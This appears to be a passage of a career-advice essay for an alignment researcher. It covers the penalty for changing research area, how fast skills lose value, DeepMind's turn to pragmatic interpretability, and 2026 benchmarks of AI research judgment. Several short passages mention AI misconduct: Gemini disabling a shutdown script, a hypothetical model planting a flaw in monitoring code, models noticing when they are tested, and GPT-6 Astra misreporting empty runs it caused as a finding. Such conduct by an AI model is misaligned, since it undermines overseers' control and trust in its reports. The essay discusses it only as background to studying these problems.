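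Patents far from their inventors' earlier work were also cited less. Among patents granted to listed companies, investors valued these less too, judging by the companies' share prices.

Some of the gap between papers comes from differences between the people who wrote them, since a researcher who often changes subject may also have less time or a weaker record than one who doesn't. Comparing papers by the same person is therefore more useful for a career choice. Hill and colleagues did this with papers from 2005 to 2010. Across all these papers, going from a pivot size of 0 to 1 lowered the chance of a hit by 7.5 percentage points. The drop was 4.1 points among papers by the same person and 3.1 points among papers by the same person in the same journal, so part of it may come from where people manage to publish.

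These effects are large compared with the 5% of papers that become hits, but the graduate would hardly notice them in her own career. The first and last rows of the table differ by 0.77, which corresponds to a drop of about three percentage points in the hit rate. If she wrote four papers, she could expect 0.2 hits at the average rate and about 0.13 fewer after the longer move, and luck would matter much more than either figure.

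People also choose when to pivot. Some leave an area because their work is going badly, and might have done no better by staying. Others contribute once to a project in a distant field without changing direction. The study counts a paper as every co-author's work, so a statistician who helps with one medical paper would seem to have made a large pivot.

### When an area loses its value

The graduate's main worry is that her method will fade, so people whose area lost value unexpectedly are particularly relevant to her. Hill and colleagues used 13,455 retracted papers to find such people. Researchers who had cited one of these papers, but hadn't written it, suddenly had less to build on. The team compared them with researchers who had published at a similar rate and cited other papers from the same journal and year.

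After a paper was retracted, people who had cited it at least twice moved 0.037 further on the pivot scale than the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to that group. Among everyone who had cited it at least once, the average move was 0.025 and the fall was 0.4 percentage points.

Losing part of the basis for their work seems to have hurt these researchers, but changing area probably doesn't explain all of the harm. If it did, a complete pivot would lower the chance of a hit by about 19 points, over four times the drop found when comparing papers by the same person. Forced moves may do more harm than voluntary ones, or the retraction may have done damage in other ways, such as spoiling half-finished projects. The study also doesn't compare people who left a damaged area with similar people who stayed, which is the comparison the graduate would most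 like to see.

Nobody retracted the main SAE papers, so failed replications in psychology may be a closer parallel than retractions. In 2015, a large project tested 100 psychology papers from 2008, and the results of 64 failed to replicate. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited one of the failures. Their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points compared with that of similar researchers, although they moved only 0.014 further on a scale where 1 is a complete pivot. If the move had caused all of that fall, a complete pivot would lower the chance of a hit by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Most of the fall must have had another cause or been chance.

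COVID-19 attracted researchers to a new problem instead of driving them from an old one. It was too early to count citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each paper by how often its journal had published highly cited papers. COVID-19 papers did better than other papers at the same distance from their authors' earlier work, but the pivot penalty offset most of that premium. The penalty appeared in about 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with about 90% for other papers that year.

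An alignment researcher who drops her current work for the newest problem could have a similar experience. She would benefit from the attention the problem gets, but would be competing with people whose earlier work had prepared them for it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to be the first to properly investigate new model behaviour, but warns that when a discovery goes viral, as emergent misalignment did, many people have the same idea.

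### Colleagues, funding and career stage

Working with people who already know an area can raise a newcomer's chances, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage of being new. Hill and colleagues found that larger teams and teams with new co-authors tended to write more hit papers. Even in those teams, however, papers did worse the further their authors had moved from their earlier work.

The penalty also appeared whether or not a paper acknowledged a grant. Papers with grants tended to involve small pivots, presumably because funders pay for specific agendas. If the graduate is funded to work on SAEs, she should ask how far the funding lets her change topic, and ask before she needs to change.

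Being early in a career doesn't help either. Among papers by the same person, a complete pivot lowered the chance of a hit by about 5 percentage points in the first three years, 4 in the next six and 3 after that. The differences between career stages could be due to chance, and another version of the analysis showed slightly larger penalties for senior researchers. The youngest group was also unusual because it included only people with five papers in the previous three years.

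PhD applicants are a closer comparison for the graduate. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants changing discipline did worse in admissions, before they had much of a reputation to lose. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact. But a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admissions penalty.

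That last result is only suggestive, because people who get such a recommendation have probably done some work in the discipline already. Still, it is a reason to do a small project with someone in the new area before applying for a job there. Fellowships such as MATS offer such projects in alignment, and a mathematician or physicist can leave with a reference from a researcher other teams know.

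### What the measure misses

One evaluator reviewed an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' study for The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), the evaluator praised the data but thought the study had under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the rewards of pivoting might come at a different time, and questioned the study's use of journals instead of fields.

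The penalty Hill and colleagues found probably doesn't depend on their use of journals, since it remained when they used 154 broader fields instead. It was also similar whether they counted citations over two, five or ten years, so papers far from a researcher's earlier work don't seem to catch up later.

The study doesn't address what a pivot leads to. It compares each paper with the author's previous three years of work, so someone who has worked in a new area for three years no longer counts as pivoting. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the first papers after a move. A researcher might accept two weak papers in return for ten good years in a better area, but the study doesn't show how often that happens.

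Citations may also understate how useful a newcomer's work is. For example, experts may overlook a good paper by someone they have never heard of. The patent data make it less likely that this is the whole explanation, but they measure commercial value, which also differs from making AI safer.

The journal measure could understate or overstate how far an alignment researcher has moved. Much alignment research appears at a few machine learning conferences, as preprints or on forums, so someone who moves from SAEs to evaluations could keep citing the same venues and hardly seem to move. Databases also treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist who always works on one topic can seem to move every year. Hill and colleagues suspect this is why three small computing fields showed no penalty, although the larger computing fields did show one.

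Patents give a better idea of what happens within a field, because examiners sort them into more than 200,000 narrow groups. The penalty was larger when measured with these groups than with nine broad sections. A change of method within interpretability may therefore carry a penalty too, even if the journals stay the same.

### The cost of staying

Staying in the same area also has drawbacks, especially when the rest of the field is moving to new topics. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning during the deep learning revolution. After 2013, researchers who stuck more closely to their earlier topics published more but had less impact. The difference built up gradually over the decade.

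This is closer to alignment than most of the evidence on pivots. A researcher could easily miss the warning, because she would keep publishing while fewer people found her papers useful. But these are correlations, and researchers who adapted may have been more able or had better colleagues. The study doesn't identify an amount of overlap with earlier work that is best for any given person.

Both findings can be true. A move can hurt a researcher's next few papers even if staying would have hurt the ones after that. Suppose that a year's work in her old area is worth 1 now and loses a quarter of its value every year. If she moves, her work is worth 0.6 in the first year, 0.8 in the second and 1 from then on. (The first drop matches the roughly 40% fall in hits that Hill and colleagues associate with entering a new broad field, but the other figures are invented.) These are the totals:

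| Time since the decision | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 years | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| 3 years | 2.31 | 2.40 |
| 4 years | 2.73 | 3.40 |

On these figures, someone with two years of funding should stay and someone with four should move. The result would change if the old area declined faster or the new one took less time to learn. Because the deep learning penalty was gradual, most researchers could probably have waited a few months, but not ten years, to see whether a new method worked.

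### The DeepMind team's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this kind of change in 2025. It had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, which might have let researchers say for certain that a model contained no deception.

The team gave up this aim gradually. In March, after the disappointing SAE tests, it gave the method lower priority. In a July interview with Wiblin, Neel Nanda said he had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in the field to a "high chance of medium big deal". Late that year, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would work directly on problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on current models.

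The team now also tries simple methods first, and it aims to check after two weeks whether exploratory work has produced anything useful. Some of that work is reading transcripts from a model's training to look for strange behaviour.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described what carried over. Interpretability researchers know how to work with activations, which can be useful even when the goal isn't to understand them. They are also used to investigating why a model did something, and have seen many such investigations go wrong. In Nanda's example, a model puts a serious security flaw in monitoring code, and developers need to know whether it was confused or acting against them before they can respond properly.

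The team says that its skills, tools and tastes "transfer well", but some of its examples support this better than others. The strongest is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers subtracted a direction that was simply the difference between the model's activations when told "you're in a test" and when told "you are talking to a real user". Finding it required skill with activations, though Nanda stressed that the ambitious attempt at full understanding contributed nothing to it.

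The team's investigation of why Gemini disabled a shutdown script is weaker evidence because it didn't use the model's internals. A careful experimenter from another field might have found the same answer. This helps the graduate if testing explanations is the most portable skill, since she can learn it in almost any experimental area.

The change was also easier for the team than it would be for her, because its members kept their employer, their colleagues and their access to Google's models. They didn't have to persuade a stranger that years of work on SAEs had prepared them for something else.

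### The case for staying with the old goal

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to the pragmatic turn. He thinks people have been much too quick to declare the original goal dead. Researchers have been finding simpler circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out particular calculations. They can also show more rigorously that these circuits describe what the model does. He also argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

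Others want to combine the approaches. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side gets something important right and misses something. It agrees with the pragmatic side that researchers need to test their ideas against real behaviour and data. In the discussion of Gao's post, one commenter was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing different approaches, provided both keep publishing.

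The disagreement is partly about how much effort each approach should get. The DeepMind team admits that, strictly speaking, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but it thinks the field should keep it as one bet among many. Its members also disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs. Nobody can yet say which side is right about full understanding, because progress on circuits doesn't show how much of a large model researchers will eventually be able to explain.

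This disagreement is useful for a specialist in circuits. If one team loses interest in her area, she may be able to join another that still believes in it, which could be easier than changing area. But there are few such teams, and she might have to move again if they change their minds. It would be safer to also learn enough about practical problems to follow the DeepMind team if she had to.

### Turning a far move into near ones

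The DeepMind team changed its goal a great deal but its skills much less, so the move was fairly small for the people involved. Someone moving from sparse autoencoders to AI governance would have to learn new methods, find new colleagues and convince new readers all at once.

A researcher could make a large move in stages. If all her recent citations are to journal A and the new area cites only journal B, moving directly gives her first paper a pivot size of 1. If she first writes papers that cite both journals equally, each has a pivot size of about 0.29. Once those papers make up her recent record, a paper that cites only journal B also has a pivot size of about 0.29. If the penalty is proportional to pivot size, the total penalty for the two steps is about 0.59 of the penalty for moving directly.

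The exact saving depends on how Hill and colleagues define distance, but their result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that scientists who often changed topic while staying close to their earlier work did best. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, a study of 2,094 high-energy physicists, notes that the laboratories DESY and SLAC also moved in small steps from particle physics to research with light. It found that physicists with more diverse knowledge changed areas more, and it presents diversifying as reasonable when the future is uncertain.

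An SAE specialist who wants to design evaluations could start by using SAE features to find out what makes a model recognize that it is being tested. She could then design tests without those signals, and later work on evaluations that don't involve SAEs. Each project would give her work to show the next group of colleagues.

This takes time, because Hill and colleagues' measure counts the graduate's old papers as recent work for three years. She has only two years of funding, so she may do better to start on a problem that already belongs to two areas, such as models that recognize when they are being tested. She could then move further into either area without a large change.

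## How fast technical skills lose value

The comparison between staying and moving used an invented rate, at which work in an old area loses a quarter of its value every year. That is a half-life of about 2.4 years. Business writers often state as fact that skills now have a half-life of about five years, or two and a half in some technical fields. If the shorter figure applied to alignment, anything the graduate learned on her first day would lose over 40% of its value before her two years of funding ended.

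### A metaphor from physics

The half-life of a radioactive substance is the time it takes half its atoms to decay. The Rheumatologist's *Scientometrics & the Study of Being Wrong* credits the economist Fritz Machlup with first applying the idea to knowledge, in 1962. Time magazine soon warned new engineering graduates that, by one estimate, half of what they knew would be obsolete about ten years later, in 1973.

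The psychologist Samuel Dubin gave the best-known definition of a professional's half-life in 1972. It is the time after training by which new developments have left them about half as competent to do their job as they were on graduating. He put it at about five years for engineers and 10 to 12 for psychologists.

Early figures for how fast engineers' skills lose value came from expert opinion and from changes in what universities taught. In 1969, for example, S. B. Zelikoff compared old and new course catalogues from engineering colleges to estimate how much of each year's education was still current. But a college may drop a course whose content is still useful, and catalogues don't record what graduates learn at work. Nobody had tested engineers at graduation and again five years later.

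Some writers also misunderstood the half-life metaphor. *Working world's obsolescence*, a 1971 newspaper article, puts the half-life of a 1960 engineering graduate's knowledge at four to seven years, and the point at which it becomes obsolete at eight to 14. But after two half-lives, a quarter of the knowledge should be left. Librarians were using half-lives for publications, and Line and Sandison (1974) complained in *'Obsolescence' and changes in the use of literature with time* that people very rarely defined obsolescence and often just assumed the idea was valid.

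### Where "five years" comes from

*Reskilling in the Age of AI* (Tamayo, Doumi and colleagues, 2023), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, puts the average half-life of skills at less than five years, and at two and a half in some tech fields. The consulting firm BCG, which worked with Harvard researchers on the project, published the same figures. The project's interviews with leaders at almost 40 organizations were about retraining and couldn't have measured how fast skills lose value.

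An earlier IBM report, *The enterprise guide to closing the skills gap* (2019) by LaPrade, Mertens and colleagues, says the half-life of skills had fallen from 10–15 years to five, and to less for technical skills. Its only source for this is the World Economic Forum's *Skill, re-skill and re-skill again* (2017), a short opinion article. The insurance broker Gallagher traces the five-year figure further back, to *A New Culture of Learning* (2011), a book co-written by John Seely Brown, a former chief scientist at Xerox. Brown repeated the figure in an interview with ATD, an association for workplace trainers. None of these sources seems to describe a measurement. *John Seely Brown* (2012), a post on the blog Solving for Pattern, objected that many skills are enduring.

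The figure of two and a half years may be older still. Smerdon wrote in the 1990s that a group of experts had estimated the half-life of engineers' skills a decade earlier. Stephens's *Continuing Education for Technical Staff* quotes estimates of about seven years for mechanical engineers, five for electrical engineers and two for software engineers. Aspiring Generalist's *Knowledge Half-Life* reports that the president of the US National Academy of Engineering gave a range of 2.5 to 7 years in 2002. The match with the 2023 figures could be a coincidence. If it isn't, people are using an estimate from the 1980s to show that skills expire faster than they used to.

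| Date | Source | Half-life of technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| About 1963 | Time | 10 years |
| 1971 | *Working world's obsolescence* | 4 to 7 years |
| 2002 | President of the National Academy of Engineering | 2.5 to 7 years |
| 2019 | LaPrade and colleagues | Less than 5 years |
| 2023 | Tamayo and colleagues | 2.5 years in some fields |

Engineers have heard for about fifty years that their knowledge has a half-life of roughly five years. Forecasters disagree about the current figure. Gartner's *What AI in the Workforce Actually Means for Your Organization* predicts that the half-life of technical skills will fall from eight years to as little as two by 2030. Its eight-year starting figure is over three times the one in the *Harvard Business Review*. Several of these firms sell training or advice about training, which gives them a reason to favor short half-lives.

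Employers expect slower change. In a World Economic Forum survey that Gallagher cites, they expected 39% of workers' existing skills to change or go out of date over five years. Even if all those skills became worthless, workers' skills would have a half-life of about seven years.

### What employers stopped asking for

Researchers can measure obsolescence in several ways. Rosen (1975), in *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge*, mentions testing people of different ages and counting citations to old publications. Job advertisements are a newer source. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared 22.7 million of them from 2007 and 2019. ("STEM" stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.)

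A skill counted as new if it appeared in job advertisements at least 1,000 times in 2019 and was absent or 20 times rarer in 2007. It counted as obsolete if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and had vanished or become five times rarer by 2019. In a comparison of advertisements from the same employer for the same occupation, about 29% of those from 2019 listed at least one new skill. In computer and mathematical jobs the share was 47%, and 16% of the 2007 advertisements for those jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

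A skill with a five-year half-life would keep only 19% of its value over those 12 years. Yet 84% of the 2007 advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed no skills that became obsolete, even though the average advertisement for all jobs listed nine skills. The comparison is rough, because employers can keep asking for a skill after it becomes less valuable, and "machine learning" meant something different in 2019 than in 2007. But employers probably wouldn't have kept asking for most technical skills if those skills had lost four-fifths of their value.

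Technical workers seem to have struggled more to keep up with new skills than to cope with old ones disappearing. Technology jobs for people with 12 years' experience required new skills about as often as entry-level jobs did. Specific software accounted for about a third of the turnover in skills. Python and R were among the fastest-growing skills, while Adobe Flash and the page-layout program QuarkXPress were among the obsolete ones.

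### A race between learning and obsolescence

Deming and Noray also asked what this turnover does to pay. In their model, a person's earnings in year t of a career are:

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − d)^(t − 1)

Here w is the rate of pay in that career, H is the skill a person brings from university, a is how much they learn each year, and d is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The middle term grows with experience and the last term shrinks.

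Suppose two people each start with 10 units of skill and learn one unit a year. If 2% of the tasks in her job and 6% of those in his change every year, she will have the equivalent of 16.3 units in her eleventh year and he will have 10.8, barely more than he started with. Employers may pay him more at the start because he already has skills they need, but his experience adds much less than hers. This model also predicts that fast learners will tend to leave fast-changing careers, because what they learn there doesn't accumulate. In the data, people with higher test scores were more likely than others to work in STEM in their early twenties, but no more likely by 40.

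The study's best-known finding is that the pay advantage of applied STEM degrees falls by more than half in ten years. It comes from an earlier version, Deming and Noray (2018), in *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, which found no such fall for pure sciences such as physics and mathematics. The published numbers are different:

| Group | Pay advantage early on | Later |
|---|---|---|
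| Computer science and engineering graduates | About 45% | 33% at age 50 |
| Graduates in other subjects working in STEM jobs | Nearly 40% | 20% within a decade |
| Graduates in faster-changing subjects, leaving out education degrees | 52% at age 24 | 16% at age 50 |

So the published advantage of computer science and engineering degrees takes until age 50 to fall by about a quarter in logarithmic terms, or from 57% to 39% in ordinary percentages. People who took STEM jobs without those degrees are the ones whose advantage halves within a decade. A popular summary, Microeconomic Insights' *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM careers*, still gives "more than half" for both degrees and jobs, although it also includes the 57% and 39% figures.

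Even if the pay advantage really did halve in ten years, that wouldn't mean the skills had a ten-year half-life. Pay rose with age for graduates in every subject, and the advantage shrank because others partly caught up, though most never did so completely. A skill can therefore lose value quickly and still be worth learning if it pays well enough at the start.

The decline also seems to come from the jobs rather than the degrees. Computer science and engineering graduates who worked outside STEM gained on other graduates as they got older. This fits the idea that general technical education keeps its value longer than job-specific tools do, though people who leave technical work may also be the ones who become managers. The popular summary concludes that much of a degree's long-term value may come from breadth rather than depth. That goes further than the data, which compare subjects and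 don't measure how broadly anyone studied.

The pace at which technical skills become obsolete has risen and fallen over time. Using newspaper job advertisements, Deming and Noray found that the skills required in STEM jobs changed much faster in the 1980s, when personal computers arrived, than in the late 1970s, and that the pace fell again in the 1990s. The pay advantage of young STEM workers over older ones rose and fell with the pace of change. If alignment is going through a similar burst of change, its current pace may not last for the graduate's whole career.

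### The end of Flash

Adobe Flash is the closest thing to a controlled case of a single tool becoming obsolete. In April 2010, Steve Jobs announced that Apple wouldn't support it on iPhones and iPads. *The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020) tracks what happened next in a large online freelance market. Job openings there that required Flash, which took months or years to learn, fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015.

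Hourly pay for Flash work didn't fall, because the number of applicants for each job stayed about the same. Specialists started applying for other kinds of work while Flash jobs were still fairly plentiful, and newcomers avoided Flash. Flash skills had a half-life of about two years measured by job openings, but hardly lost value measured by hourly pay. Anyone who gives a half-life for a skill has to specify which measure they mean.

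Outcomes also varied between developers. Those who were younger, less specialized or had good alternative skills left fastest, while older ones lost both pay and hours. Experience with Flash didn't fully carry over to other tools.

The published version of *The death of a technical skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2025) explains why people left Flash work before pay fell. Part of the reward for a job is what a person learns from it, and that part lost its value as soon as Flash had no future. Older workers minded less because they had fewer years left to use new skills.

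A junior alignment researcher should consider what she would know at the end of a project, even though one more SAE paper may be easy to fund and publish. When demand for Flash collapsed, its developers could move into a huge market for other web skills. An SAE specialist has far fewer employers to choose from, so a similar collapse might leave more people competing for each job.

A journalist who had made graphics in Flash wrote in Fortune (2017) that learning a programming language is "a skill in and of itself". A second language is easier to learn because the programmer already knows what a loop is and how to find a bug.

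### How fast papers age

Citations offer another measure of how quickly research knowledge becomes outdated. In 1982, the economist John McDowell compared how fast citations to academic work decline in different fields, to learn how much a career break sets a scholar back. According to Deming and Noray, he found that citations decline faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English. A physicist who takes several years off may therefore have more to catch up on than a historian.

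This general pattern probably holds for alignment, since alignment has more in common with physics than with history. But in a growing field, citations can make papers seem to lose value faster than they do. Suppose the number of papers published each year doubles every two years, and researchers cite papers of all ages equally often. Half of all papers will be less than two years old, so they will receive half of all citations. The literature will seem to have a half-life of two years, although no paper has lost any value.

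People also stop citing ideas that everyone has absorbed. Few papers that use a linear probe cite the statisticians who developed logistic regression, though logistic regression is not obsolete.

### A worked example

None of this gives a half-life for any alignment skill, but a calculation can show which assumptions matter to the graduate. If a skill has a half-life of h years, the share of its value left after t years is:

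2^(−t/h)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose one researcher puts all her effort into learning a tool, and the value of that skill halves every two years. After four years, 25% of the value is left. Another researcher puts half his effort into the same tool and half into fundamentals, whose value halves every 15 years. After four years, he has half of 25% plus half of 83%, or about 54% of the original value.

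That leaves out the benefit of depth. If concentrating on the tool makes the first researcher 50% more valuable at the start, she stays ahead for about 2.3 years. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | How long the specialist stays ahead |
|---|---|
| None | 2.3 years |
| Tool's half-life is 1 year | 1.1 years |
| Tool's half-life is 5 years | 7.5 years |
| Fundamentals' half-life is 10 years | 2.5 years |
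| Fundamentals' half-life is 30 years | 2.1 years |
| Head start is 25% | 1.3 years |
| Head start is 100% | 3.7 years |

The case for specializing in a tool depends most on the tool's half-life, which nobody has measured. Whether fundamentals last 10 years or 30 hardly matters. The size of the specialist's head start also matters, so a specialist who really is twice as good has a decent case for specializing despite the risk of obsolescence.

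The result also depends on whether the graduate cares about the value of her work on a given day or its total value since the start. The second researcher becomes more valuable on a given day after 2.3 years, but the specialist's early lead keeps her total ahead for about 5.6 years. Someone who needs results soon therefore has more reason to specialize than the 2.3-year figure suggests.

This example unrealistically assumes that neither researcher learns anything new. Suppose instead that a person adds one unit of skill every year. In a tool with a half-life of two years, she can never hold more than about 2.9 units, and she reaches three-quarters of that limit after four years. With a half-life of 15 years, the limit is about 21.6 units. A newcomer can therefore catch up with a veteran much more easily in a short-lived tool than in statistics.

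The formula also assumes that a skill's value falls smoothly and never recovers. The value of Flash skills held up for a while after Jobs's announcement and then collapsed, and reinforcement learning became more useful again after DPO had seemed to make it unnecessary. The example also adds the two kinds of skill together, even though a researcher needs both, since someone who knows statistics but no current tools won't produce an interpretability paper.

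### Which alignment skills are likely to last

Nobody has measured how long alignment researchers' skills keep their value. The order below is mostly inference from job advertisements and the history of alignment methods, and there is less evidence for the lower rows than for the top one.

| Skill | Likely durability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A particular library | A few years, sometimes less | Specific software turns over quickly in job advertisements |
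| A method | Anything from two years to more than ten | SAEs lost priority within two years, while linear probes have lasted a decade |
| Programming in general | Longer than any one language or library | Inference, partly from developers who moved on from Flash |
| Statistics and linear algebra | Decades | Inference: RLHF still uses a statistical model from 1952 |
| Experimental design | Decades | Inference: the same checks apply to probes, SAEs and newer tools |
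| Clear writing | Decades | Inference: researchers have to explain results whatever the method |
| Judgment | Varies with what the judgment is about | Inference: see below |

These estimates measure usefulness, but a skill can stay useful even as people need to pay less for it. Programming is an example, now that AI writes so much code.

It is hardest to estimate how fast judgment loses value. Employers tend to rank it highly, and an IBM executive told Fortune (2025) that the premium is now on making the right judgment calls, "not the tech skills". But employers' preferences change. In IBM's surveys, executives put technical abilities at the top of their list in 2016, but by 2018 they put flexibility, time management, teamwork and communication there instead.

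Some of an alignment researcher's judgment also loses value over time. Knowing which SAE features are likely to be artefacts will be useful for about as long as researchers use SAEs. Knowing that a near-perfect score usually means something is wrong with the test data should stay useful much longer. A senior researcher may not be able to tell these two kinds of judgment apart, since both feel like experience.

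The graduate faces a less sharp choice between durable and perishable skills than the two researchers in the example did. She can only learn experimental design by running experiments, and she needs some method to run them.

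## What AI assistance and short horizons change

By October 2026, a language model could choose experiments more efficiently than human experts on some tasks. Experimental design had looked like one of the safest skills for the graduate to learn because it has outlasted so many methods, but AI may take over skills that would otherwise have lasted for decades. If that happens soon, she will also have less time to use whatever she learns.

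### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, ranging from selecting training data to making a model resist adversarial prompts. To separate judgment from coding, they limited each model to describing experiments and interpreting the results. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for every model and ran it on a single chip, using up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt.

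They also recruited 24 experts, some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who worked with the same coding agent but couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure is the hours the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the hours the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model with that ratio would match an expert's 40 hours of experiments in about 17 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The ratio for leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

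Their final scores improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent progress has therefore done more to speed up reaching a good result than to improve the final result.

The tasks also suited AI because each had a clear score that researchers could check within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That comparison put the model at a disadvantage, since the experts had seen their scores. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

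The best experts were better at recognizing noise. They began by measuring how much the results of identical runs varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Neither side was very inventive, though. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in 540 of the models' final submissions or in the experts' submissions.

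### Choosing problems and noticing findings

Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a fixed problem, so they didn't test whether models can choose a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this for alignment. Baig, Joren and Benton asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, then kept 92 pairs on which agreement was high. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten points either way, so the model may be hardly better than guessing.

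But the benchmark uses researchers' shared opinion as the right answer, and many of them were too optimistic about SAEs in early 2024. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) instead compared models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The models matched human communities on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

Models have also struggled to invent methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked them to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models hadn't seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

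The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, the leading models met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported the empty runs as a key finding about the models it was testing.

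In a second round in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

These results complicate the advice to invest in judgment because it outlasts specific methods. A skill can remain useful even after it stops being scarce. Models seem to be best at the kinds of judgment that get quick, clear feedback, probably because developers can train them on that feedback. Nanda tells newcomers to learn these same skills first. The graduate still needs them to learn anything harder, but she can't expect them to set her apart for long.

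Choosing problems is harder for AI to learn, but for much the same reason it is harder for her to learn, and harder for an employer to see that she has learned it. On present evidence, AI seems to affect research skills roughly like this:

| Skill | Effect of AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running experiment code | Replaces much of it | One coding agent served both the experts and the models |
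| Choosing the next experiment when there is a clear score | Starting to replace it | The best model reached the same scores in less than half the time |
| Telling a real effect from noise or a faulty setup | Makes it more useful | Models produce more results but still miss basic flaws |
| Choosing the problem | Makes it more useful, for now | Faster experiments make a bad choice more wasteful |

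Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a way to track these changes. It lists more than 60 research tasks and rates how far AI has automated each, from 0 (no use) to 5 (hardly any human involvement). At level 3, a person still makes the decisions and combines the parts of the work. At level 4, she makes a general request, corrects the AI as it works and approves the result. A researcher whose tasks have reached level 4 depends heavily on knowing what to ask for and when to reject the result.

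### Cheaper breadth or more valuable depth?

An assistant that can write a working SAE experiment in an afternoon makes it easier to learn several methods. It could also make depth more valuable if it takes an expert to notice that the experiment is wrong. Studies of other kinds of work give some support to both ideas, but none of the studies below tested alignment researchers.

The best evidence that AI makes breadth easier to acquire comes from customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant had learned from the company's past conversations,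 so it could pass on what the best agents did. An assistant can probably help someone learn linear probes in the same way, because they have a long literature, but not a method that is two months old.

Experts gained less from the AI tools of early 2025. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied 16 experienced programmers doing 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But programmers may still misjudge how AI affects their speed, and a newcomer could be at least as wrong about how well she understands a method.

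Neither study tested what people learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Those who could use AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. They finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding bugs. Participants who asked the AI for explanations, rather than just for code, tended to learn more.

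Bastani and colleagues (2025) found something similar among nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised maths with a standard one solved 48% more during practice but scored 17% lower when they had to work alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

So the graduate could use AI to get results from four methods in two months and still not know when to distrust them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI assistant lets her and an expert each run ten experiments a month, and that three of each person's ten have a serious flaw. If she catches one of the three, she accepts nine results, two of which (22%) are wrong. If the expert catches 80% of flaws, about 8% of the results he accepts are wrong.

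The examples above suggest that, if the graduate has to choose, AI help strengthens the case for going deep in experimental design and statistics and learning most methods as she needs them. A researcher could see that a fifth of Astra's runs had returned nothing by looking at the raw output before interpreting the average, without being an expert on any particular method. Repeating a run to measure noise doesn't require that expertise either. Some flaws do take a specialist to spot, such as an SAE feature that stays at zero because a narrower one has absorbed its examples.

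With an AI assistant, she could run a standard experiment with each of the four methods in a week or two instead of spending six months on each, as long as she also worked through one small case by hand. If she plans to build her reputation on one method, she should do much more of that work herself.

### How long the human work may last

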